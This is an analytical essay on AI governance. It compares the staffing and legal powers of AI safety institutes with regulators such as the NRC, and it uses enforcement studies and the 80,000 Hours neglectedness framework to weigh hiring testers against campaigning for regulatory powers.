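In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency revised its penalty policy for hazardous waste and raised fines to 10 or 20 times their previous level. Stafford (2002), in *The Effect of Punishment on Firm Compliance with Hazardous Waste Regulations*, examined how firms responded, and later reported in *Resources* that compliance increased.

A regulator would find it very hard to match a change of that size by hiring. The probability of detection can't exceed 1, so a regulator that already catches 20 percent of offenders can raise its expected penalty at most fivefold by catching the rest. It can multiply the penalty by ten without hiring anyone, as long as firms can pay and officials are willing to impose it.

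This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat, because the agency did not randomly choose which firms would face higher fines. Other changes in the early 1990s may also have improved compliance, such as greater familiarity with the rules or higher public expectations. Firms may expect smaller fines than a policy specifies if officials settle for less in individual cases.

Stafford also reported that a higher probability of inspection makes hazardous-waste facilities more likely to comply. If inspections and higher fines both improve compliance in the same industry, a government can trade some of one for the other, as in the middle range of the model. But neither finding shows the rate of exchange, such as how many inspectors could replace a tenfold increase in fines. Calculating that would require estimates of both effects for the same firms at the same time.

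### Why extra staff achieved so much in some places and so little in others

The studies started from very different levels of supervision. The thrifts went from normal oversight to almost none. In California, the researchers compared firms that received a visit with firms that received none and had not been inspected in the previous two years. The Gujarat regulator was already visiting the average plant more than once a year. Diminishing returns would produce this pattern even if inspectors were equally good everywhere. In the invented example, the first 20 staff raise the chance of detection by 33 percentage points, while going from 80 to 100 staff raises it by less than 7.

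The cases also differed in how inspections were targeted. The Gujarat regulator already targeted the worst polluters when it chose which plants to inspect, so inspectors sent to random plants had less to find. In California, the random inspections were in industries that already had many injuries. The supervisors lent to the thrifts' district knew almost nothing about individual thrifts, but nearly all the thrifts had gone without proper supervision for two years, so there were many problems to find wherever the supervisors went.

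Inspectors also learn more from a visit in some fields than in others. An inspector can see that a machine is missing a guard, and can check a thrift's loans in the records it has to keep. But a factory's emissions vary with the hour and with what it is making. Doubling the number of brief samples would still leave most of the year unmeasured, so a better measuring method may achieve more than another team of inspectors.

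The most important difference for whether staff can make up for weaker powers is what happened after inspectors found a problem. In the thrifts' district, the emergency inspections led to a wave of enforcement. In Gujarat, a plant with moderately high readings usually got only a citation or a warning, and the experiment did not significantly increase closures. The regulator already had the legal power to penalize those plants more severely but rarely used it, and adding inspectors changed little. It probably needed a milder penalty that it was willing to use often. The researchers suggest a tax on emissions or tradable permits to pollute.

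### A few firms and rare disasters

Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so their regulator largely avoids Gujarat's problem of choosing which of thousands of factories to visit. But within each company, officials must still decide which models to test, and for which dangers, without knowing everything the developer knows. Additional experts could help a great deal if they cover dangers that nobody has examined, but less if they repeat tests the developer has already run.

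The number of staff per firm is also a poor measure of regulatory capacity. The EU AI Office has about 40 people to examine frontier models, far more per leading developer than American regulators ever had per thrift. But thrifts did similar business from year to year, and supervisors could apply what they learned at one to the next. A new model may have abilities that no earlier model had and need tests that nobody has written.

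Fines have a more serious limit, because a developer may have much more at stake than a polluting factory. Suppose delaying a release to fix a safeguard would cost a developer €1 billion, and its worldwide turnover is €20 billion. The EU's AI Act allows a maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover, or €600 million. The developer would save money by releasing the model even if it was certain to be caught, so hiring more evaluators could not make the fine a sufficient deterrent. A 3 percent fine would be enough to deter a firm with a turnover above about €33 billion, provided detection was nearly certain. The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model could also deter the smaller firm, since losing a product may cost more than any fine.

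A fine also can't undo a very large harm. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, its developer might not have enough money to compensate the victims, and the fine would come too late to protect them. For this kind of risk, the power to halt a release matters more than the size of a fine.

The effect of more staff or stronger powers on such harms would be difficult to measure. Injuries are common enough for researchers to detect a 9.4 percent fall across 818 workplaces, though with a wide margin of error. There are only a few developers, and the disasters may never have happened before, so a similar study could run for decades without a result. Researchers would need to measure earlier signs of danger, such as how easily testers can bypass a model's safeguards, and show that those signs predict serious harm.

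The thrift study is the closest of the four to this situation. Riskier lending was visible in the accounts well before the very expensive failures, so competent supervisors had time to find it and act. If dangerous models also show early signs of trouble, more staff could prevent a great deal of harm where officials already have the power to intervene. The study can't show what the same supervisors would have achieved without that power. The other three studies and Jackson and Roe's comparison of securities regulators have the same limitation, because in each case the regulator could already punish the firms it oversaw.

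## Can AI institutes be compared with empowered regulators?

Every regulator in those studies could already punish the firms it oversaw, so their lessons apply to AI institutes only if institutes and regulators can be compared. Some people think they can't, because a body that studies models is a different kind of thing from one that gives orders. Others would compare them freely, because both spend public effort on the same risk. A narrower position is to compare them one function at a time, by who licenses, who inspects and so on, and by how many people do each job.

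### The argument that they are different kinds of body

An institute produces findings, while a regulator makes decisions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a plant's owner to act when an inspector finds a cracked pipe, but when a tester at the UK's AI Security Institute finds a jailbreak, the developer decides what to do about it. On this view, faulting the institute for never fining anyone is as odd as faulting a university laboratory for the same reason.

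The NRC and the British institute also use their staff differently. A firm that wants an NRC licence must supply evidence that its reactor is safe, so reviewers spend much of their time checking that evidence. The institute's testers have to look for dangers in a model themselves, because its developer is not required to give them evidence. A hundred people may therefore assess much less at the institute than at the NRC.

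Both points are correct, but the NRC itself employs people of both kinds. In its *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*, the NRC asks for 88 full-time posts for research on operating reactors, including work on fire safety and the ageing of materials. The people in those posts study hazards and advise others, much as the British testers do. Only the commissioners, who never number more than five, can issue a reactor licence (Stein, *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*), so everyone else at the NRC can only advise on that decision.

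Researchers at the NRC have colleagues with the power to act on their findings, while those at the British institute do not. This difference is a matter of degree. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department had both testers and the power to stop Anthropic's models, but in separate offices. That arrangement falls somewhere between the British institute and the NRC, and placing it there requires comparing all three.

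Funding is a better reason to be cautious about the comparison. The NRC expects to collect $756 million of its proposed $892 million budget, about 85 percent, in fees from the firms it licenses. An institute that licenses nobody can't charge such fees, so it depends on what a finance ministry will give it. A body's headcount is therefore partly a result of its powers, and a comparison of headcounts alone already includes some of the difference in powers.

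### The argument that public effort can be added up

Finding a flaw in a frontier model makes it safer whether the tester works in London, Brussels or Washington. One could therefore measure how much governments are doing about these models by adding up the staff of the bodies involved, regardless of their legal status. The EU AI Office has about 40 people who examine these models, the British institute has 100 or more technical staff, and CAISI, its American counterpart, probably has a few dozen staff, for a total of roughly 200.

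Headcount is a reasonable answer to the narrow question of how many public experts are looking at frontier models, as long as the testers don't all repeat the same tests. It doesn't measure what happens after they find something.

The method breaks down when the NRC joins the list, and not only because a reactor and a language model pose different risks. The 2,606 posts in the NRC's request cover a great deal besides reactor safety:

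| Part of the NRC | Full-time posts requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|
| Operating reactors | 1,276 |
| New reactors | 306 |
| Nuclear materials and waste | 419 |
| Corporate support | 542 |
| Inspector general | 63 |

Comparing the NRC's whole staff with a count of British technical staff would set testers against a total that also includes accountants and lawyers. The NRC's materials and waste staff include people who oversee the radioactive materials used in medicine and industry, and its inspector general's staff audit and investigate the agency itself. Even the total for operating reactors covers training, research and rulemaking, as well as 303 licensing posts. The posts most like those of the AI testers are the 280 that the NRC lists for inspecting power reactors and making sure they follow its rules.

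### The NRC's staff in 2026

Even the NRC's total depends on the date and the method. *Nuclear Power*, a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that the NRC lost about 500 staff on net between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly to voluntary retirement. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), a commentary that defends the NRC's changes, gives the GAO totals as 2,957 at the start of that period and 2,477 at the end.

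The NRC is smaller than its budget documents suggest. Congress funded 2,802 full-time equivalents (years of full-time work) for fiscal 2026, but the NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026) projected that the agency would use only 2,282. In the first three months of 2026, 173 people left and ten joined. Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026) reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and added 59. Freedom Bunker reports that hiring had overtaken departures by the spring.

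A 2024 law let the NRC hire people directly, pay them more flexibly and award bonuses. GAO found that by July 2026 the NRC had given 18 people bonuses totaling $335,000 but had not used the other two powers.

According to Freedom Bunker, losing staff did not make the NRC less capable. In late September the NRC approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small reactor, after 14 months, four months ahead of schedule. Most of the people GAO interviewed were not worried about safety or delays. This is some evidence that the NRC can license reactors with fewer people, but an early permit doesn't show that the reviewers would have caught a dangerous design. GAO considered it too soon to judge whether new methods had made up for the lost staff.

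Inspection may suffer more than licensing. In *Trump has undermined the agency*, Nilsen (2026) reported for CNN on an internal proposal to cut annual inspection hours at existing plants by 40 percent. Officials said the cuts would not affect the resident inspectors. The NRC lost a sixth of its workforce in two years but kept its legal powers over reactor owners, so a comparison based on powers alone would miss the loss.

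### Three states with powers over developers

Some American officials already have legal powers over frontier developers. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the laws share core requirements that developers publish a safety framework, issue transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, which California and Illinois define as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

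California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act came first and has applied since January 2026. Developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can ask a court for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and its penalties rise to $3 million after a first violation. Large developers must also make disclosures similar to registration, name a contact and help fund the scheme (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and the attorney general will enforce it.

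In July 2026, Illinois copied New York's penalties and 72-hour deadline and added an annual audit, which neither of the others requires. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check that it complies with the law. A firm that qualifies later gets 90 days, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general each receive the audit report. The developer must also publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

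Law firms differ slightly on who enforces the Illinois law. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the emergency agency and the attorney general share oversight and enforcement, while Latham & Watkins say that only the attorney general can enforce the law. These accounts are consistent if the agency handles the paperwork and the attorney general brings the cases. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* supports this reading, since it says the agency is responsible for running the reporting system, issuing guidance and writing annual reports.

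None of the three states has published how many people will enforce its law. An attorney general's many lawyers enforce everything from consumer protection to environmental law, so counting them all would be as misleading as counting the NRC's accountants. The laws partly make up for a small staff by requiring developers to report without being asked, and Illinois also requires them to hire an auditor. The weakness of this arrangement is that developers choose and pay the people who check them. In Gujarat, factories polluted less after researchers made such private auditors more accountable to the regulator.

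### The five powers side by side

The table below gives each body or law one of five marks for each of the five powers. "By agreement" means that a firm consents and may withdraw its consent. "Through another body" means that another organization holds the power or does the work. A power counts as used only if there is a public example of officials using it by 1 December 2026.

| Body or law | License | Inspect | Compel information | Halt | Penalize | People on the matching function |
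|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | In law and used | In law and used | In law and used | In law and used | In law and used | 280 posts for inspecting power reactors (requested April 2026) |
| EU AI Office | None | In law but unused | In law and used | In law but unused | In law but unused | About 40 examining frontier models (summer 2026) |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | By agreement | By agreement | None | None | 100 or more technical staff (2026) |
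| CAISI | Through another body | By agreement | By agreement | Through another body | Through another body | A few dozen in total (2026) |
| California's law | None | None | In law but unused | None | In law but unused | No published figure |
| New York's law | None | None | In law but unused | None | In law but unused | No published figure |
| Illinois's law | None | Through another body | In law but unused | None | In law but unused | No published figure |

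The NRC easily qualifies as an empowered regulator. It licensed the BWRX-300 for construction, and its inspectors work at every plant. It regularly requires reactor owners to answer technical questions in writing, and it has fined many firms. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

Several of the other marks need qualification. The EU AI Office has only partial power to inspect. In CAISI's row, the other body is the Commerce Department's export control bureau, which can also penalize a firm that ignores a licence requirement, though it never had to penalize Anthropic. None of these three state laws expressly lets an official halt a model, so an attorney general who wanted to stop a release would have to find a legal ground outside them.

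### Why the marks should not be added up

The marks can be converted into a rough score by giving 0 points for none, 1 for an agreement or another body, 2 for an unused legal power and 3 for a used one. On this scale, the NRC scores 15, the EU AI Office 9, CAISI and Illinois 5 each, California and New York 4 each, and the UK AI Security Institute 2.

By this count CAISI has more than twice the capacity of the British institute, but all of its extra points come from another office's powers. CAISI itself has no more power over developers than the institute has, and its staff is smaller. CAISI also ties with Illinois, where the attorney general will be able to take a developer to court.

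One problem is that the marks only rank arrangements. A used power is better evidence of capacity than an unused one, but nobody knows whether the step from "none" to "by agreement" is worth as much as the step from "in law but unused" to "in law and used". The scoring gives both steps equal weight. If a used power counted for 10 points instead of 3, the EU AI Office would have 16 points and the NRC 50, so the Office would drop from 60 percent of the NRC's score to 32 percent, though neither body had changed.

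The same mark can also cover very different powers. The EU AI Office and Illinois both have a legal power to penalize that they have not used, but the European fine can reach hundreds of millions of euros for a large developer, while the Illinois maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. "In law but unused" applies to California's law, which has bound developers for most of a year, and to New York's, which had not yet taken effect on the date of the table. "Through another body" applies to both an audit that Illinois will make compulsory and an export order whose legal basis lawyers doubt.

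Finally, adding up points treats each power as if it worked independently of the others. An official who can demand documents but can't punish a refusal can expect documents only from cooperative firms, but the sum still gives full credit for the power to demand them.

### When the weights matter

Some bodies can be compared without deciding how much each power is worth. Suppose a body's capacity is a weighted sum of its scores, w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … , where each x is its score on one power or on staff and each weight w is zero or more. If body A scores at least as high as body B on every x, A ranks at least as high whatever the weights are, because each term in A's sum is at least as large as the matching term in B's. This is still true if the points for each mark change, as long as a better mark never gets fewer points than a worse one.

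The NRC has the best possible mark for all five powers and more people on the matching function than the British institute or CAISI. Someone who cares only about staff and someone who cares only about powers should therefore both rank it first among the three. On powers alone, Illinois's law ranks at least as high as California's, because the two rows differ only in the audit.

This result depends on matching the British testers with NRC inspectors, which seems right because both examine a firm's product. If we matched them with the 88 posts for research on operating reactors instead, the institute would have slightly more people and the NRC would no longer lead on every count. The result also compares total staff rather than how many people each body needs. The NRC expects to oversee 95 power reactors, so its 280 inspection posts come to about three per reactor, while the British institute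 deals with a handful of developers. Staff per firm is a poor measure too, as the thrifts showed, but a body can rank first on every count and still have too few people for its job.

The EU AI Office and the British institute can't be ranked this way, because the Office has more powers and the institute has more people. Their order depends on the weights. To see how, give each body a powers score equal to the share of the five powers it holds by law. The Office gets 0.8, if its partial power to inspect counts in full, and the institute gets 0. For staff, divide each headcount by 100, which gives the Office 0.4 and the institute 1. The overall score is then

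w × powers + (1 − w) × staff

where w is the weight on powers.

| Weight on powers | Staff divided by | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 100 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 25% | 280 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

The Office leads easily in the first row, but the institute leads in the second, where staff gets most of the weight. The two tie when powers get about 43 percent of the weight.

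The third row uses the same weights as the second but divides staff by the NRC's 280 inspection posts instead of the institute's 100 people, which puts the Office back in the lead. Someone could therefore state the weights openly and still determine the ranking by choosing the divisor. Nobody has evidence that would settle which weights or divisor to use, so "the Office has more powers and the institute has more people" is a better summary than any single score.

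### Davis-Besse

A body can also have powers and staff and not use them. In 2001 the NRC had every power in the table and far more experts than any AI body has today. It nearly shut down a reactor that turned out to be badly damaged, but then let it keep running.

The reactor was at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, owned by FirstEnergy. On 3 August 2001, after inspections at other plants had found leaks, the NRC sent the owners of similar reactors a bulletin about cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. According to a draft of the later order, the NRC staff had sorted these reactors into four groups by how likely their nozzles were to crack.

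FirstEnergy's answers did not satisfy the NRC staff, who wrote an order to shut down the plant. Travers (2001), the NRC's most senior official below the commissioners, told them in *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01* that the order would take effect as soon as it was issued and would require the reactor to stop producing power by 31 December 2001. The staff planned to wait at least five working days before issuing it.

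The NRC never issued the shutdown order. FirstEnergy resisted it, saying the reactor could run safely until a refuelling stop planned for the end of March 2002. According to NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, the NRC allowed the plant to run until 16 February. The staff had accepted that a few more weeks would add little risk. In December 2002, the NRC's own inspector general concluded that the agency had made the decision largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown.

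In March 2002, with the reactor shut, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten almost all the way through its six-inch-thick steel lid, as CBS News reported. GAO's *NRC Needs to More Aggressively and Comprehensively Resolve Issues* (2004) called this the most serious safety issue at an American commercial reactor since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The plant did not produce electricity again for more than two years. In April 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its largest up to then.

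GAO hired three engineering consultants, who thought that the NRC's reasons for allowing the delay "lacked credibility". The NRC (2004) objected that a draft of the GAO report did not give a balanced account of the NRC's actions. The objection was partly fair, because the acid had been corroding the lid for years and an order in December would have revealed the damage only a few weeks sooner. But the staff did not know how thin the lid had become when they agreed to wait, and it might have burst during those weeks.

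The unused order still had some effect. FirstEnergy shut the reactor down about six weeks earlier than it had wanted, presumably because it knew that the NRC could close the reactor sooner. An institute without powers would have had nothing to bargain with. The case supports the view that a legal power can change a firm's conduct before anyone uses it. It also shows that the NRC's mark for halting operations, "in law and used", does not predict whether the NRC will use the power again. The NRC had used it at Peach Bottom 14 years earlier but did not use it at Davis-Besse.

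Pressure on the NRC may now come from the White House as well as from companies. A February 2025 executive order required independent agencies to send regulatory decisions to the White House before finalizing them. In June 2025, the White House dismissed a commissioner whose term ran until 2029. Stein argues that the NRC was never wholly independent of the rest of government and that this is not necessarily a problem. He may be right about the history, but commissioners who can lose their jobs may hesitate to issue an order the president would dislike.

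### A fair sentence

Comparing AI institutes with regulators one function at a time is slower than the alternatives, but it produces statements that people on every side can check. For example, the NRC asked for 280 full-time posts to inspect 95 power reactors in the year from October 2026. The reactors' owners must admit its inspectors and obey its orders. The UK AI Security Institute has 100 or more technical staff, who test the models that developers choose to share and can't stop a release.

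The claim that "the NRC has 25 times the staff" comes from dividing the NRC's 2,477 employees by the institute's 100 technical staff. Dividing only the NRC's inspection posts by 100 gives a ratio of 2.8. Using the roughly 150 resident inspectors of 2022 gives 1.5, and using the posts for research on operating reactors gives slightly less than 1. All four ratios are arithmetically correct, so a writer can pick one that makes AI oversight look understaffed or well staffed.

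Even the best of these ratios leaves out how many reactors or models there are to examine, and whether the firm or the official has to prove that something is safe. It also leaves out legal powers, so it would not change if Parliament gave the institute a right to demand access to every frontier model.

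## How authority and resources enter a neglectedness judgment

Donors and people choosing a career want to know how much good one more person or one more million pounds would do, and they rarely need to rank the NRC against the UK AI Security Institute. If they base their estimate on neglectedness, it depends on which people they count and on whether and how they account for legal powers, which no headcount includes.

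### The three-factor formula

80,000 Hours, an organization that advises people on careers with social impact, compares problems by their scale, solvability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines scale as how much better the world would be if we solved the problem. Solvability is the share of the problem that we would solve by doubling the effort now devoted to it. Neglectedness depends on how many people or dollars the problem already has. An essay on the framework, *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, writes the three factors out as ratios:

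good done ÷ extra person = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person)

The ratios on the right are scale, solvability and neglectedness, in that order. The middle terms cancel, which leaves the good done by one extra person.

Adding one person to a problem increases the total working on it by 1 percent if there are already 100 people, but by only 0.1 percent if there are already 1,000. Neglectedness is therefore 1 divided by the resources already in use, so a problem with a tenth of the staff is ten times as neglected.

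This makes sense if every doubling of resources achieves about the same amount. Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that many fields work roughly like this. A field contains problems of very different difficulty, and if the hard ones are no more valuable on average than the easy ones, the next doubling of effort produces about as much benefit as the last. Total benefit then grows with the logarithm of resources R, and the benefit of one more unit is proportional to 1/R. He limited the claim to the middle of a field's development, when people have made some progress but still have problems to solve.

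80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two points represent a tenfold difference. A problem with 100 full-time staff or $10 million a year scores 8 for neglectedness, and one with 1,000 staff or $100 million a year scores 6. The scoring table has columns for money, staff and active supporters, but not for laws.

### Where legal authority belongs

A legal power can't be added to total resources, because officials don't use it up. The European Commission can demand documents from one developer and still demand them from the next. Each demand takes staff time, but the headcount already includes those staff. A legal power also doesn't change the scale of the problem, since an epidemic would kill as many people whether or not an official could have stopped the model that helped start it.

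Legal powers affect solvability because they help determine what happens to testers' findings, and therefore how much a government would gain by doubling its testers. Much of the progress against ageing, similarly, probably comes from general biomedical research that isn't aimed at ageing. 80,000 Hours usually leaves such indirect effort out of the neglectedness score and adjusts solvability instead. By the same reasoning, the budget of the Commerce Department's export control bureau should stay out of a count of AI oversight, but the bureau's ability to stop a model should affect the estimate of what more American testers could achieve.

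When regulators lack legal powers, an extra tester can achieve less, but an extra person drafting legislation may achieve more, because there are more powers left to win. Anyone estimating how solvable AI governance is therefore has to say what the extra people would do. People who draft and campaign for new powers are also a resource, so they belong in the headcount.

### Using the same fact twice

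Suppose governments employ 500 people to oversee advanced AI, and 40 of them work for a body with enforcement powers. If someone counts only those 40 as regulators, the field looks 12.5 times as neglected as it would if all 500 counted. If they also give it a low solvability score because the other 460 have no enforcement powers, they count the lack of powers twice.

To illustrate the size of the error with invented numbers, suppose each official with powers solves 0.06 percent of the problem, each official without them solves 0.01 percent, and extra people do as well as the existing ones. Doubling the whole staff would solve 7 percent of the problem. If all 500 had powers, doubling the staff would solve 30 percent, so the 7 percent figure already accounts for how much less the 460 officials without powers contribute.

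| Staff counted | Increase from one extra person | Share solved by doubling | Share solved by one extra person |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 0.2% | 7% | 0.014% |
| Only the 40 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 0.06% |
| The 40 for neglectedness, all 500 for solvability | 2.5% | 7% | 0.175% |

The first two rows correctly give the value of an extra person in a field with the present mix of jobs and of an extra official with powers. The third row is too high for either kind of hire, at 12.5 times the figure for the average job and nearly three times what an official with powers can achieve. The opposite mistake is to start from the 40 and then lower the 2.4 percent because of the other 460, whom the calculation already excludes.

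A factor of 12.5 is worth about 2.2 points on the scale that 80,000 Hours uses. The organization treats a difference of 3 points or less between two problems as a close call and has reasonable confidence in a difference of 4 or more. This error could therefore make a close call look like a clear result.

80,000 Hours warns that a narrowly defined problem often looks more pressing than a broad one, and that a motivated person can exploit this. It recommends using one definition throughout. Somebody who counts only the 40 should therefore limit the estimate of scale to the harm that this one body might prevent, rather than all the harm that AI governance might prevent.

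An analyst can also weight staff by usefulness, as long as neglectedness and solvability use the same weights. In the example, an official with powers counts as six without them, so the 500 people are equivalent to 700 officials without powers. Doubling that total still solves 7 percent of the problem, and adding one official without powers solves 0.01 percent, as in the original calculation.

A similar problem arises when people compare governance with technical safety research. The UK AI Security Institute's scientists both test models and do research, so they could count towards either field. Suppose 100 of the 500 government staff do research of this kind, and another 500 people do technical safety research elsewhere. If the 100 count as governance staff, the two fields are the same size. If they count as technical researchers, governance has 400 people against 600 and looks 1.5 times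 as neglected as technical research. Counting them in both fields gives a total of 1,100 people when there are only 1,000. Dividing each person's time between the fields would avoid this, but institutes would have to publish how their staff spend their time.

### Can neglect be a bad sign?

Even a careful count may be little help in judging where an extra person would do the most good. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* describes a world in which all donors have the same values and the same information. Whenever one cause offered more good per pound than another, donors would move money to it until the advantage disappeared. Every funded cause would then be equally good at the margin, whether it had a thousand staff or ten. Causes with no funding would be worse, which is why donors would not have funded them.

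Real donors and governments are less well informed than this, so the argument only weakens the link between neglect and opportunity. The essay suggests looking for problems that others neglect because they care less about the outcome. 80,000 Hours agrees that neglect is a good sign only if the reasons for it are bad.

At least one reason for the low funding of AI oversight looks bad. According to Transformer, the low figure in the House bill on CAISI came from a House rule on costs. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed with the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, that the centre could use more resources. When the people in charge of a budget say it is too small, outsiders have less reason to suspect a hidden justification for it.

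A lack of legal powers is harder to interpret. A government may withhold them because it worries less about catastrophic risk than the donor does, or because its officials expect licensing to work badly. The donor should see an opportunity in the first case, but in the second the donor should find out what the officials know.

*Against neglectedness*, an essay written in response to 80,000 Hours, makes a different criticism, arguing that work on some problems yields most of its benefit only at the end. For example, a campaign to eliminate an infectious disease has to reach every region, because the disease can spread again from any region where it survives. For such problems, the last unit of effort isn't worth less than the first, so a large existing effort is no reason to avoid them.

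Campaigns for legislation are somewhat like this. A bill that gets 45 percent of the votes changes no law. The discussion below *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* includes the point that if everyone knew exactly how the vote would go, persuading more voters would be worth nothing until a majority was within reach. In practice nobody knows this, so each extra supporter raises the chance of success a little. A failed bill can also have some effect if it persuades developers that a law is coming.

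Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, accepts that multiplying the three factors gives the expected value of extra work if they are defined precisely, but doubts that people usually apply them that way. People count the resources already spent because doing so is easy, but those resources matter only as evidence of what the next unit would achieve. Oesterheld adds that the benefits of extra work fall off at different rates in different fields, so adding staff can have very different benefits in two fields with the same headcount.

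Another criticism, which bears directly on powers, is that the formula adds up all resources, although a field may have plenty of one input and too little of another. *A formalization of negelectness* (the misspelling is in the title) gives an example in which output is 100 × √(labour × capital). One field has 10 units of labour and 100 of capital, while a second has 30 of each. The first looks less neglected because it has almost twice the total resources. Yet an extra unit of labour adds about 158 to output in the first field and only 50 in the second, because the first has so much capital and so few people to use it.

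The essay lists political capital among the possible inputs, and a reader could add legal authority in the same way. A realistic model would also have to give some influence to bodies without that authority, such as the UK AI Security Institute, because multiplying staff by authority would imply that they achieve nothing.

### Hiring staff or campaigning for powers

One invented model that does this is

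effect = (b + a) × √S

where S is the number of staff, b is the influence they have without legal powers, and a is what powers add. The square root builds in diminishing returns, so a body needs four times the staff to have twice the effect.

An institute with 100 staff, b = 1 and no powers has an effect of 1 × √100 = 10. A donor or government could pay for 44 more staff, which would raise the effect to √144 = 12, a gain of 2. Or it could spend the same money on a campaign for powers worth a = 1, which would raise the effect to 2 × √100 = 20 if it succeeded, a gain of 10. The two options have the same expected gain if the campaign has a 20 percent chance of success, because 20 percent of 10 is 2.

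| Influence without powers (b) | Present effect | Gain from 44 staff | Gain from powers | Chance at which the campaign breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| 4 | 40 | 8 | 10 | 80% |

With b = 4, each extra person achieves four times as much, but the powers still add only 10. The campaign now needs an 80 percent chance of success. The case for hiring rather than seeking powers is therefore stronger when the institute is influential than when it is ignored. To match the gain from powers, the institute would need 300 more staff with b = 1, but only 57 with b = 4.

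When the choice is between powers and a 44 percent increase in staff, the break-even chance is 20 percent × b/a. Only the ratio of b to a matters, so influence doesn't need a unit, but someone still has to judge whether powers would add a quarter as much influence as the testers already have, as much again, or more.

The model assumes that the campaign costs the same as the 44 staff. If it cost as much as 22 staff, the thresholds would fall to about 10 percent for b = 1 and 42 percent for b = 4. If it cost as much as 88 staff, the threshold for b = 1 would rise to 37 percent, and with b = 4 even certain success would not justify the campaign. The 44 staff also need salaries every year, whereas a successful campaign is a one-time expense for a law that may last for decades.

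The square-root relationship is also an assumption. If the effect grew with the natural logarithm of staff, which is closer to the assumption behind the neglectedness formula, the 44 extra staff would add less and the thresholds would fall to about 8 and 32 percent.

A person choosing a career can make the same calculation on a smaller scale. One more tester at an institute of 100 with b = 1 adds about 0.05 to its effect. To match that, a campaigner would have to raise the chance that the powers become law by half a percentage point, or by about two percentage points if b = 4. Very few people could honestly claim to change a national law's chances by that much on their own.

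### How influential are testers without powers?

The best measure of b would be the share of an institute's findings that lead a developer to change something, but neither the British nor the American institute publishes that share. Public evidence suggests b differs a good deal between them.

In the model, a British institute with three times CAISI's staff would have about 1.7 times the effect. In the safety documents that Transformer examined, developers credit several discoveries to the British testers and none to CAISI. The modeled difference looks too small to explain this, though the documents cover only a few models.

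CAISI may have lost further influence since the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments, because it can no longer use publicity to sway developers. According to the Associated Press, Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and by then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. OpenAI presumably finds the tests useful, but it might also prefer a well-funded tester to a regulator that could give it orders.

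The value of b also depends on what the testers ask for. It may be high for easy repairs, such as patching a jailbreak, but close to zero for halting a release. If so, extra staff would add almost nothing when the testers want a release halted, and the money would be better spent on a campaign, even one with a small chance of success.

Every regulator in the field studies of inspectors and fines had powers, so the studies provide no evidence about b, but they do provide some about a. Gujarat's regulator seldom used its powers on moderately polluting plants, so a was small for those plants regardless of the regulator's legal powers.

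### Waiting for powers, losing them and misusing them

In the model, staff and powers both arrive at once. In practice, a government can sometimes obtain or use a power overnight, as the Commerce Department did with its letter in June 2026, while the EU AI Office has had to recruit its experts slowly. Kratsios told the House committee that it is hard to recruit testers who could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted CAISI to attract talented people for limited "tours of duty".

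If the institute may gain powers suddenly, there is a case for hiring first. In the example with b = 1, the 44 extra staff add 2 to the effect without powers and 4 with them. If there is an even chance that powers will arrive whatever the campaigners do, the staff add 3 on average. A campaign for powers would add 12 instead of 10 if the extra staff were already in place.

But experts hired too early may leave before the agency gets its powers, especially if they took short-term posts. CAISI has already had departures, according to the Associated Press. Agencies also sometimes have time to hire before they can use new powers. The EU had about two years between adopting the AI Act and enforcing its rules on general-purpose models, yet its evaluation unit was still small when that period ended. Hiring first is most useful where a government is likely to act in an emergency, without such a delay.

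Powers can also disappear or go unused. The Commerce Department withdrew its order after 18 days. If officials are only 50 percent likely to use a new power, its expected value falls from 1 to 0.5 and the break-even chance doubles, to 40 percent for the institute with b = 1 and 160 percent for the institute with b = 4. At 160 percent, hiring would be better even if the campaign were certain to win.

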